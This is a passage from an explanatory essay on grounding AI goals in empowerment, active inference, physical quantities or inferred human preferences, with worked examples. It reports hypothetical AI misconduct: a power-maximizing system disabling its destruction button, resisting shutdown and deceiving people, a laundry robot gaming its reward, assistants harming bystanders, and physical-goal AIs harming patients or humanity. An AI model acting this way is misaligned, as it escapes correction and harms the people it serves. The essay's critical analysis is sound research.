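The results are good evidence that stopping at uncertain points makes a coding assistant more useful. They are weaker evidence for empowerment as a general goal, because the method uses the predictability of code as a stand-in for the programmer's options. The code most people would write next may also be wrong for a programmer who wants something unusual.

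### When more options help nobody

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that maximizing a person's empowerment can make all of that person's goals unattainable. In the paper's example, a person has three steps and might hold any one of four goals. A robot can make a board of seven switches work or let the person pursue the goals, but not both.

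With the board, the person can flip one of the seven switches or do nothing at each step, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits. With the robot's help, the person can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or reach none, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximizes empowerment therefore chooses the board, even though none of the person's possible goals involves a switch.

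An engineer could fix this case by leaving the switches out of the state, but that choice would rely on knowledge of what people might want, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also ran simulations in which every outcome was a possible goal, so no option was useless. In each of 1,000 random environments, they ranked the 50 states by the person's empowerment and by a measure based on the chance of attaining each goal. The rank correlation was 0.58, which means the two rankings put about 79% of pairs of states in the same order. Empowerment is thus a reasonable rough guide to what people can achieve when all the options could matter to them, but even then the state with the highest empowerment is often not the one that scores highest on the other measure.

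### Helping one person at another's expense

People who share a space can get in each other's way, and an assistant that serves one of them may make this worse. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using simulated five-by-five grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They trained some assistants to maximize the user's empowerment over three steps and others to pursue the user's apparent goal. The table shows how often the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. Each row covers 100 randomly generated layouts.

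| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Pursuing the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Harming people was not part of the assistants' objectives, but one that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. The 96% figure was probably so high because freezing the bystander kept them out of the user's way. Assistants that maximized empowerment had less reason to freeze the bystander, because their calculations assumed that the bystander would move at random.

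The percentages also depend on using a random assistant as the baseline. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant leaves the box there. A random assistant sometimes moves it by accident, so leaving it counts as disempowering the bystander. If Yang and colleagues had instead compared each assistant with no assistant, the trapped bystander would have lost nothing, so the baseline determines whether failing to help a stranger counts as harming them.

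Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximized the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where serving the user alone had disempowered the bystander, this assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. They weighted the two people equally, and wrote that there is "no ground truth as to who to prioritize".

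### Adding up people's power

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes an objective for an AI system that affects many people. It replaces Klyubin's empowerment with a measure of whether people can attain goals. The system needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people would pursue each one, but it does not need to know anyone's actual goal.

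For each goal on the list, the system estimates the probability C that the person would attain it, with a discount for delay. The person's power in bits is

I = log₂(C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + …).

The exponent ζ determines how much reliability counts. Two goals that are certain to be reached give 1 bit for any ζ. Four goals with a 50% chance each also give 1 bit if ζ = 1, but 0 bits if ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham recommend.

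They then combine people's power with the formula

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …),

where a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. Suppose Ann and Ben have 1 bit each, meaning that each can choose between two certain goals. A proposed change would leave Ann with one goal (0 bits) and give Ben 10 bits.

| Plan | Ann | Ben | Simple sum | P with ξ = 0.5 | P with ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
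| No change | 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Change | 0 | 10 | 10 | −0.04 | −0.001 |

The change is an improvement under the simple sum and with ξ = 0.5, but not with ξ = 1, however much Ben gains. With ξ = 3, gains to as many as seven people in Ben's position could not make up for Ann's loss.

Heitzig and Potham derived the shape of these formulas from explicit axioms. One axiom is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement. They call ζ, ξ and the other constants "normative parameters". This is much more transparent than Solvay's unexplained coefficient, because a reader who objects to the treatment of Ben can see which number to dispute.

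They predict that a system with this objective would often behave well. If people give the wrong order 10% of the time, for example, it might ask for one confirmation before obeying. It would also make binding promises, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. In most cases it would let people pause it, but it would disable a button that would destroy it, because pressing it would permanently end its help to people. It might also deceive people about one another if that raised their total power.

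*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier paper on the same objective, listed manipulation and resistance to shutdown among the objective's possible effects. Both papers say that these effects occur only when they increase human power, so it isn't clear that they are undesirable. But this defence holds only if the formula measures everything important about power, which a person deceived by the system might reasonably dispute.

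The formula also needs a fixed list of people. With ξ = 1, P would fall from 0 to −0.58 if a third person with 1 bit joined Ann and Ben. A system that could change the list would have a reason to prevent births, and deaths might count as improvements. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that population ethics and the question of who counts as human would cause difficulties on a large scale.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with AI assistants, defines disempowerment partly by whether people still act on their own values. By this definition, an assistant that replaces a user's judgement about a forest with its own may disempower the user even if every choice remains available. The paper also describes a case in which technology changes people's behaviour and makes them less skilled, but does not count it as disempowerment. It might well count as disempowerment under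 a measure of what people could do without the technology.

The designers of these systems therefore had to settle several questions that the idea of keeping options open leaves unanswered:

| Work | Whose options | Over what period | What counts as a different outcome | How they are added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wissner-Gross and Freer | The simulated system's | A horizon τ, set by the experimenter | A different path of any part of the system | Each forced disc acts independently |
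| Salge and Polani | The person's and the robot's | A few steps | A difference the chosen sensors detect | A weighted sum |
| Ellis and colleagues | The programmer's | Up to the next uncertain point in the code | Different code, with a threshold η | One person only |
| Yang and colleagues | The user's | Three steps | A different state of the grid | Bystander ignored, or equal weights |
| Heitzig and Potham | Those of everyone on a list | The whole future, discounted | Attaining a different goal from a list | Extra protection for the least powerful |

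### Are options useful for almost any aim?

Supporters can acknowledge these choices and still defend the general approach. Money, health and freedom of movement help people with very different aims, so an assistant that doesn't know what someone wants is very unlikely to make a mistake by protecting all three. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that optimal agents tend to seek power across a wide range of objectives, which supports part of this argument.

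This is a good reason for an assistant to be careful with other people's options, especially where a mistake would be permanent. A cleaning robot that is unsure whether a box of old letters is rubbish should leave it alone, because the owner can still throw the letters away later but can't get them back once they're gone.

The same theorem is also a reason to worry about machines that protect their own options. If power helps with almost any aim, it also helps with harmful ones, and a machine that people can switch off has fewer possible futures than one they can't. In 2013, Gizmodo presented Wissner-Gross's theory as an explanation of how a superintelligence might dominate the world. The defence of these objectives therefore depends on whose options the system keeps open. Salge and Polani observed that control over a shared part of the world is limited, so an agent that controls it completely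 leaves the other with none.

Options also differ in value, even if having more of them is useful for many aims. Most people would give up the use of a thousand light switches to keep the use of one hand. An assistant could count only the options that people have reason to care about, as Heitzig and Potham try to do with their list of goals, but someone has to choose which goals to list.

Options are also valuable partly because people use them up. Someone who spends their savings on a house, marries or has a child gives up many possible futures for one they prefer. An assistant that only kept options open would have a reason to discourage all three. Counting options over a longer period might weaken that reason, since a house or a family also creates new possibilities, but few people marry to have more choices later.

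People sometimes want fewer options for their own good. A gambler who asks a casino to ban him loses the option of going in, and an assistant that counted his options only three steps ahead would treat the ban as harm. Over ten years, the ban may protect his savings and give him more options than it took away. But he would have a good reason to ask for it even if he gained only as many options as he lost.

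## Minimising surprise: the free-energy principle and where preferences enter

Empowerment rewards an agent for having many possible futures. The neuroscientist Karl Friston started from almost the opposite observation, that living things survive by keeping within a narrow range of conditions. A person's body temperature stays near 37 °C, and a fish stays in water. About twenty years ago, Friston proposed the free-energy principle to explain how brains process information, and he later extended it to everything that maintains itself. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026), Bert de Vries writes that, under suitable assumptions, such systems can be described as if they minimize a quantity called variational free energy. Active inference applies this idea to perception, learning and action, and some engineers now build agents on it.

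If one quantity could guide everything an agent does, its designer might not need to give it a goal. Whether this works depends on how the quantity is defined.

### Surprise and variational free energy

The surprise of an observation is −ln p, where p is the probability that the agent's model of the world assigns to it. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. An observation with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.61 nats.

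Calculating surprise exactly can require adding up every possible cause of an observation, which is often impractical. Variational free energy is easier to work with:

F = surprise + gap.

The gap measures how far the agent's belief about the causes is from the best belief its model allows. It is never negative, so F is never less than the surprise.

Suppose someone wakes at night to a dripping sound. Their model gives a 20% chance that the tap leaks, a 90% chance of dripping if it does, and a 10% chance of dripping (from rain, say) if it doesn't. Dripping then has a probability of 0.26 and a surprise of 1.35 nats. If they go on believing that a leak is only 20% likely, their free energy, F, is 1.86. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, raises the probability of a leak to 69%, and F falls to 1.35. No further change in belief can lower F, but fixing the tap can, because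 silence has a surprise of only 0.30. Perception thus lowers free energy by changing beliefs, and action lowers it by changing what the person observes.

### Two quantities with one name

Thermodynamic free energy, U − TS, is measured in joules. Variational free energy is also a difference, the average of −ln p(s, o) minus the entropy of the agent's belief, where s is the cause and o the observation. Its first term measures improbability instead of energy. In *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, Gottwald and Braun (2020) trace the concept from nineteenth-century thermodynamics to models of intelligent behaviour, where they find two different notions of free energy, both applications of statistical inference.

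Variational free energy depends on a model. A plumber in the same house who already suspects the tap is less surprised by the sound of the drip, although the physics is the same. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (2009), Friston and two colleagues warned readers not to confuse this free energy with the thermodynamic kind.

*Waking and dreaming consciousness* (2012) points out that average surprise over time is entropy, and concludes that organisms can resist the second law by minimising surprise. But this is the entropy of the organism's sensations, which is different from thermodynamic entropy. For example, a heater that keeps a room at a constant temperature makes the sensations of the person inside more predictable, while it raises the thermodynamic entropy of the world.

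Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) treats thermodynamic free energy as a property of a large collection of systems and variational free energy as a property of a single one, and relates the two when the collection has settled into a steady state. It also cites Landauer's limit, the least energy needed to erase information. For 4.32 bits at room temperature, this is about 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. The limit is the same whether the bits record a plan to heat a hospital or a plan to burn it down, so an agent can't use it to choose between them.

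### Information gain and preferences

To plan, an agent has to score observations it hasn't made yet. Active inference uses expected free energy, G, for this:

G = expected surprise relative to preferences − expected information gain.

The agent favours plans with a low G. Information gain is the amount by which it expects an observation to reduce its uncertainty. If a robot's charger is equally likely to be in either of two rooms, reading a sign that shows which one gives an information gain of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Because information gain lowers G, the agent explores without a separate reward for curiosity.

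The other term depends on the prior preferences, which assign high probability to observations the agent is supposed to seek. *From Artificial Intelligence to Active Inference* (2025) gives the examples of warmth when the agent is cold and water when it is thirsty. An observation with a low preference probability counts as surprising, so the agent avoids it.

Suppose an agent can enter a room at 20 °C or a room at 30 °C. It knows both temperatures, so neither choice offers any information. Its preferences are 0.9 for 20 °C and 0.1 for 30 °C:

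| Preferences (20 °C, 30 °C) | G of the 20 °C room | G of the 30 °C room | Lower G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | −ln 0.9 = 0.11 | −ln 0.1 = 2.30 | 20 °C |
| 0.1, 0.9 | −ln 0.1 = 2.30 | −ln 0.9 = 0.11 | 30 °C |

Swapping the two numbers sends the agent to the other room, even though the equations and the air in the rooms are the same in both rows.

Many programs also choose partly at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(−βG), where β is a number the designer sets. With the first pair of preferences, the agent enters the 20 °C room 90% of the time if β = 1 and more than 99.9% of the time if β = 4. So the designer sets the agent's preferences and also how consistently it acts on them.

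Expected free energy (G) also needs its own justification. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) explains that variational free energy is an upper bound on surprise, whereas expected free energy is not. An argument that organisms minimise variational free energy therefore doesn't by itself show that they minimise expected free energy.

### The dark room problem

Critics have repeatedly asked why, if organisms minimize surprise, they don't find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Thornton, Friston and Clark debated this question in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), written as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher.

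Friston, the physicist, replied that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as on its sensations. A dark room makes sensations uniform, but a creature that expects food, warmth and company will be surprised to find none. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) likewise calls the problem a misunderstanding of the word "surprise".

A simple calculation shows how the reply works. Suppose a kitchen offers eight equally common sights and a dark room offers only darkness. A person's model gives each kitchen sight a probability of 0.12 and darkness 0.04. A cave beetle's model gives each kitchen sight 0.005 and darkness 0.96.

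| Measure, in nats | Dark room | Kitchen | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the sensations alone | 0 | 2.08 | Dark room |
| Average surprise for the person | 3.22 | 2.12 | Kitchen |
| Average surprise for the beetle | 0.04 | 5.30 | Dark room |

Friston accepted the beetle's result, since some animals do live in caves. The reply avoids the absurd prediction that everything alive will seek out the dark, but it does so by putting the goal into the model, where different probabilities would produce a different goal.

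The word "expects" can hide the difference between a forecast and a preference. A prisoner who has spent a year in a dark cell can correctly forecast that tomorrow will be dark too, and still want to get out. An agent in that cell should give darkness a high probability in its forecast. To make the agent try to leave, its designer has to give darkness a low probability in its preferences, whatever the forecast is. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) notes that researchers have used the same symbol for both probabilities, although they usually differ. It adds that preferences mostly stay constant during a run, so the agent doesn't revise them when its forecasts improve.

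Thornton thought the reply left a dilemma. The principle predicts that agents will seek out the dark room if they have no model beyond the raw frequencies of their sensations, but it fits any behaviour if they can have any model. He imagined four robots with cameras that see a pink blob at a football match and all act to minimise surprise. One crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edge. Another finds blobs normal and does nothing. A third wanders off to stare at a tartan flag, whose texture suits its model. The last recognises the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

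Friston answered that only one model would have the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution or a designer would select it. But a camera fixed on a blank wall would have very little surprise, and its pictures would be useless to a broadcaster. A designer who wants good pictures of football has to select robots for the quality of their pictures. Evolution selects models without anyone choosing a purpose, but it selects them for survival and reproduction.

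*Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of a textbook with the same title, defends the free-energy principle against the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who had restated the dark room objection. The reviewer argues that models differ between species and individuals, so what an organism minimizes "needs to be assessed in each specific case". This is a good answer for a biologist, who can study an animal to find out what it expects, but an engineer building a new agent has no animal to study.

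AI systems can have a version of the dark-room problem. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes a laundry robot that earns an internal reward for cleaning dirty clothes and might exploit weaknesses in its design to earn more. For example, it might dirty clean shirts to wash them again.

### Building agents on active inference

De Vries argues that active inference could help robots catch up with animals. He thinks a football team of toddlers would probably beat the current champion humanoid robots. In his design, perception and planning minimize the same quantity through many small local calculations, so a robot short of time or battery power could stop early and act on a rougher answer. The paper makes a theoretical case and has no benchmark comparisons. *Behavior Generation for the Real World* (2026), a robotics tutorial, relates its method to active inference and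 matches the prior preferences to the robot's goal function. Programmers supply that function in ordinary robots too.

*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) found that researchers had paid hardly any attention to how preferences should be set. It says that setting preferences "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function", the usual way to give a learning system a goal. The paper tested four kinds of preferences on agents that had to cross a three-by-three grid between opposite corners in four moves. Some preferences were "hard", with nearly all the probability on one square, and others were "soft", with more probability on squares nearer the goal. Some also specified a target square for each step.

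All ten agents with hard preferences and step-by-step targets reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. For agents without the step-by-step targets, the success rate dropped sharply at around the fiftieth episode, then recovered to at least 60% in most episodes. But these agents learned more about the grid and discovered all six successful routes.

They also sometimes scored routes that failed above routes that worked. Suppose the preferences give 0.9 to the goal and divide the rest equally among the other eight squares. On a familiar successful route, the agent predicts three steps away from the goal, with a penalty of 4.38 nats each, and then arrival, with a penalty of 0.11, for a total of about 13.3. On an unfamiliar route, it assigns equal probability to every square at each step. The expected surprise is then 3.91 and the information gain 2.20, so the penalty is 1.71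 per step and only 6.8 for the whole route. If the preferences instead gave 0.9 to the correct square at each step, the familiar route's total would be just 0.4. Other terms in the agents' calculations partly offset this effect, but it shows that specifying the right destination may not be enough to get an agent there.

Other researchers want to use active inference to align AI with human values. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) uses it to build a theory of how minds with different models of the world could understand each other. *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that a system with a "wise" model of the world might behave well without external rules, though it concedes that a switch to full active inference may be premature. Someone would have to decide which models are wise, and people with different values might disagree.

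### Caring about a partner

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, make one such decision explicit. Their agent scores an action by

G = (1 − λ) × G for itself + λ × G for its partner,

where λ is an "empathy" weight between 0 and 1. They tested it in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator nothing. In these tests, G was simply the expected payoff with a minus sign.

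When both agents had the same λ, they cooperated with each other in about 1% of rounds at λ = 0.1, 53% at 0.4 and 99% at 0.7. Agents with λ = 0 never settled into cooperation, even when they learned to predict their partners. The experiment separates knowing what a partner will do from caring how the partner fares, and Albarracin and colleagues expect the same result from any agent whose design keeps the two separate, whether or not it uses active inference.

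A fixed λ also made agents easy to exploit. If an agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability p, cooperating is better under these payoffs whenever 5λ − p − 1 is positive. At λ = 0.6 this is 2 − p, which is positive for any p. Against a partner that always defected, the agent predicted the defection almost perfectly but kept cooperating and earned nothing.

Like Solvay's coefficient, λ is a weight that somebody has to choose. Albarracin and colleagues set it from outside the model, and acknowledge that the model therefore can't explain where concern for others comes from.

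### Inherited and learned preferences

Friston argues that evolution equips living things with prior beliefs, such as an aversion to dehydration, which experience then adjusts. This is a plausible account of why people seek water, and it resembles the argument that an organism's need to maintain itself gives it norms. A newly built robot has no evolved priors, but it could acquire preferences by learning or by artificial selection, and researchers have proposed both.

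In a simple form of learning, an agent comes to prefer what it has often observed. Suppose it starts with a count of 1 for each of two room temperatures, 20 °C and 30 °C, and adds 1 for every day it spends at either. If a broken thermostat keeps its room at 30 °C for eight days, the counts become 1 and 9, and its preferences become 0.1 for 20 °C and 0.9 for 30 °C. The agent now prefers the heat because of a fault, although nobody set that preference directly. Whoever chooses its surroundings influences what it will want, as do the people whose behaviour it copies. Torresan and colleagues left learned preferences for later work.

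Albarracin and colleagues suggest that an agent could adjust λ during an interaction, learn it slowly over a lifetime, or inherit it through selection across generations. They are working on the first, which might let an agent stop cooperating with someone who exploits it.

Selection could easily favour selfish agents over empathic ones. Against an empathic partner, a selfish agent earns 5 points and an empathic agent earns about 3. Against a selfish partner, a selfish agent earns 1 and an empathic agent earns nothing. Selfish agents do better in both cases, so if partners meet at random and the game's payoffs determine who reproduces, concern for others would tend to die out. A designer could prevent this by letting agents choose their partners or by making their reputations public, but the preference for cooperative agents would then come from the designer.

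Albarracin and colleagues also doubt that adjusting λ to fit the circumstances would be enough, since an agent can learn when understanding others benefits it and then use that understanding to exploit them. They think an agent may need something like social urges, which it could satisfy only if its partners fared well. An engineer who built in such urges would have to decide which partners count and what faring well means.

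## What is left to choose when a goal is written in physical terms

An engineer who builds an agent on active inference still has to set the agent's preferences. If the goal were stated directly in physical quantities, such as energy or entropy, the designer might have less to specify. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (Tegmark, 2014) gives one reason to want such a goal and one reason to fear it.

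### Tegmark's argument

As an AI becomes more capable, it will understand the world better and may discover that its goal makes no sense. Tegmark imagined an AI whose programmers tell it to maximize the number of human souls that go to heaven. At first it encourages compassion and church attendance. Later it learns how human minds work and concludes that there are no souls, which leaves it without instructions. He thought that "maximize the meaningfulness of human life" might fail in the same way. Words such as "good" and "meaningful" exist because of how people evolved, and an AI may find no exact definition for them.

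Tegmark concluded that goals expressed only in physical quantities are the only ones people can now program with a guarantee that they will stay well defined. But he saw no reason to believe any of them would be good for people. The table lists quantities he considered and, for each, a result most people would reject. He raised the objections to entropy and consciousness himself.

| Quantity to maximize | Possible result |
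|---|---|
| Entropy | A uniform universe in which nothing changes |
| Share of matter in the form of one organism, such as humans or *E. coli* | Planets turned into human bodies, or into bacteria |
| Causal entropy | A machine that protects its own options against people |
| The AI's ability to predict the future | A simpler world, with fewer unpredictable people in it |
| The universe's computing capacity | Computers in place of forests and cities |
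| Amount of consciousness | 10 billion people in unbearable suffering instead of 9 billion happy ones |

Tegmark also argued that humans are a historical accident and not the best solution to any well-defined physics problem. A superintelligent AI with a physical goal could therefore achieve that goal better by eliminating us. This is plausible but unproven, since nobody has examined every possible physical goal. An atom-by-atom description of a happy city would also be a physical goal, and an AI pursuing it would have a reason to keep people alive. But whoever wrote the description would first have to know what makes a city happy.

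### Do physical goals stay well defined?

Even the guarantee is doubtful. Three years before Tegmark's paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) described an agent that has learned classical physics and must keep a region at a set temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, so it can't tell which states meet its goal.

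De Blanc proposed translating the goal by finding the closest match between the old model and the new one. In his test, an agent tries to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four cells, then learns that it has five. The program matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one and split the new middle cell about equally between two old cells, so the agent still headed for the right-hand end. He called the method ad hoc and said it was impractical for large models.

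The essay *ontology identification* considers an AI with the goal of making as much diamond as possible, which seems exact because diamond consists of carbon atoms that each bond to four others. Suppose the AI's programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and the AI later learns that a carbon atom has six protons. It then has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, counts as carbon. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds but is heavier, and these facts don't settle whether the AI should make diamonds from it. The essay compares this to asking whether chimpanzees are persons, which people can't answer just by measuring brains.

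More recent work gives some support to Tegmark's hope. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions but use different internal concepts. They prove that one agent's concept is sure to have a counterpart in the other's model if it meets two conditions:

- any one part of the system is enough to determine it;
- once it is known, the parts give no further information about each other.

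The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions. A thermometer in any corner gives the same reading, and someone who knows the temperature can learn nothing more about the molecules in one corner by examining those in another. Temperature may therefore survive the change of physics that worried de Blanc.

But a concept doesn't have to be physical to meet these conditions and stay well defined. The side of the road a country drives on comes close to meeting them, because people can learn it from any one street. A stable concept is also not necessarily a good goal. An AI could understand temperature perfectly and still need someone to tell it whether to keep a room at 20 °C or 200 °C.

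Two proposals from 2026 show where a purpose can enter a physical theory of AI. In *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, Fagan (2026) measures intelligence as the useful work an agent causes per unit of information it irreversibly processes. To count only work that serves a task, he adds a mathematical operator that picks out the "goal-relevant component", and someone has to specify this operator.

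*Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) proposes computing environments in place of a stated goal. In these environments, every action uses energy, and harmful behaviour uses too much to continue. Such a system would have no reward function to exploit and no human evaluator to deceive. The paper adds the condition that designers take sufficient care over the environment's physics. This is demanding because a lie may take no more energy to produce than the truth. The designers would have to decide that lying is harmful and then find a way to make it use more energy.

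### Reading the goal off human behaviour

If physics doesn't supply a goal, an AI might get one by watching people. In inverse reinforcement learning, the AI looks for a reward function, or numerical score for outcomes, that would explain what someone does. It then tries to increase that score.

Several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Suppose a commuter travels from home to the station and then to the office. She might assign 10 points to arriving at the office, or 4 points to reaching the station and 6 to going on to the office, with −4 for turning back. The same journey is best under both reward functions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that expert behaviour determines the reward only up to changes of this general kind. The change does little harm here, since an assistant using either reward function would help her get to work.

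Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified a more serious ambiguity. People make mistakes, so their behaviour depends on what they want and also on how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann call the second part the planner. An observer sees only the combined result. A man who smokes every evening could fit any of these descriptions:

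| What he wants | How he pursues it | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|
| To smoke | Sensibly | Buy him cigarettes |
| To be healthy | Badly, because of his addiction | Help him to stop |
| Nothing | He follows a fixed routine | Nothing |
| To do exactly what he does at each moment | Perfectly | Let him carry on |
| To avoid everything he does | He always picks the worst action | Stop him from doing any of it |

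More observation would not help, because each description can be made to predict the same actions in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem to show that an AI that knows nothing about the person's planner can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible, whatever it does.

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. A program that already describes the smoker's behaviour needs only a few extra lines to produce any of the last three rows. It also takes very little extra code to reverse an explanation, by putting a minus sign in front of what he wants and another in front of how he pursues it. The two signs cancel, so the behaviour stays the same. We therefore can't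 use simplicity to distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite, at least when it is measured in any reasonable programming language.

They also argued that the explanation people would find sensible is more complicated than the strange ones, because it has to specify the size of every human bias. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. But they offered this only as a conjecture, and it is open to doubt because the sensible explanation, even if long, might be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. Physicists could face a similar puzzle, since "whatever happens, happens" fits every observation, yet preferring simple theories has worked well in physics.

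This objection doesn't solve the problem of the minus sign. A physicist who only wants to predict events can use either of two theories that make the same predictions, but an assistant that gets the sign wrong will do the opposite of what the person wants. A programmer could prevent this by assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. The assumption is very reasonable, but observation alone can't establish it, because "doing better" already depends on what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises "normative assumptions" and describe their result as an instance of Hume's is-ought problem. Their result is also consistent with Russell's barrier theorem.

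Later researchers have mostly tried to find out which assumptions are needed and how much error the wrong ones cause. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports evidence that a wrong model of human behaviour can lead to large errors about what people want, and that these errors shrink as the model improves. A programmer may therefore not need a perfect theory of human irrationality.

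A correct model may still not be enough. Many people would take £100 today over £110 tomorrow, but would choose £110 in 31 days over £100 in 30. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied agents that discount the future this way. They found that such agents' behaviour generally reveals too little about their preferences to identify the best course of action for them.

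Beliefs cause a similar difficulty. A woman who carries an umbrella on a dry day may expect rain or may simply like umbrellas. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that researchers can separate beliefs from wants by assuming one and inferring the other. They may assume that a tennis server wants to win and infer what he believes, or assume that people's beliefs are accurate and infer what they want. It is safe to assume that a professional tennis player wants to win, but there is no agreed measure of success for a whole life.

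Many researchers leave these decisions unstated. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a substitute for them, and 91% did not specify whose values they meant.

### A hospital's heating

Suppose an AI runs the heating in a hospital. The temperature outside is 0 °C, and the building loses 50 kWh of heat a day for every degree that it is warmer than the outside air. The AI compares two plans:

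- *Warm* keeps the wards at 20 °C with an electric heat pump. They need 1,000 kWh of heat a day. The pump uses 400 kWh of electricity and takes the other 600 kWh from the outside air.
- *Cool* keeps the wards at 15 °C with hot water at 60 °C from a nearby boiler house. They need 750 kWh of heat a day, all of it from the water.

The AI could score the plans by energy use, by efficiency (heat delivered to the wards divided by energy put in), by dissipation or by entropy production. Dissipation here means the net heat released to the surroundings, as in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*. To find the entropy production, the AI divides this heat by the outside temperature, 273 kelvin, and subtracts any entropy that arrived with the hot water. For one day at the hospital, this gives

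- Warm: 400/273 ≈ 1.47 kWh per kelvin
- Cool: 750/273 − 750/333 ≈ 0.50 kWh per kelvin.

Cool releases more heat but produces less entropy, because water at 60 °C can do little work in the first place.

The system boundary could also include the energy suppliers. If the power station turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity, Warm uses 1,000 kWh of fuel a day. If the boiler house and its pipes deliver 80%, Cool uses 938 kWh. Nearly all the fuel's energy could have done work, and all of it ends up as heat outside, so the AI can find the entropy production by dividing the fuel's energy by the outdoor temperature, 273 K.

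Finally, we can extend the time horizon to 30 days. Suppose patients recover more slowly in the cool wards, so the hospital must open a spare wing for the last 20 days. The wing needs another 200 kWh of heat a day. The table shows which plan wins. It lists Warm's figures first and gives entropy in kWh per kelvin.

| Objective | Hospital only, 1 day | With suppliers, 1 day | With suppliers, 30 days |
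|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest energy use, kWh | Warm (400, 750) | Cool (1,000, 938) | Warm (30,000, 33,125) |
| Highest efficiency | Warm (2.5, 1.0) | Warm (1.0, 0.8) | Warm (1.0, 0.8) |
| Most dissipation, kWh | Cool (400, 750) | Warm (1,000, 938) | Cool (30,000, 33,125) |
| Lowest entropy production | Cool (1.47, 0.50) | Cool (3.66, 3.43) | Warm (110, 121) |

For the hospital alone, the same plans win over 30 days as over one day. Warm wins on efficiency in every case, but only because efficiency here means first-law efficiency. By second-law efficiency, which compares each plan with the physical ideal, Cool wins for the hospital alone, at 29% to 17%.

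The patients affect these scores only through the heat they require. If the sickest patients died quickly instead of recovering slowly, the spare wing could stay closed. Cool would then use 28,125 kWh over the 30 days, less than Warm. An AI free to consider other plans could use even less by switching the heating off. If its goal were to maximize dissipation, it could open the windows and run the heating at full power.

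A simple requirement fixes much of this. If the doctors insist on 20 °C in every ward, hot water from the boiler house has to supply 1,000 kWh of heat a day, which takes 1,250 kWh of fuel. The heat pump then uses less energy, whether or not the AI counts the energy its suppliers use. Energy use is now a sensible way to choose between heating systems because the doctors have already decided how warm the patients should be.

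### Fewer choices, and easier to inspect

A defender of physical objectives could reply that the hospital example supports them. The designer has to choose a quantity, a direction, a boundary and a horizon, and all four fit on one page. The hospital's managers can see the choices, recalculate the table with other figures and object to the result. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* proposes a checklist like this for researchers who compare the energy efficiency of AI systems, so that they state their boundary, time horizon and method of counting costs.

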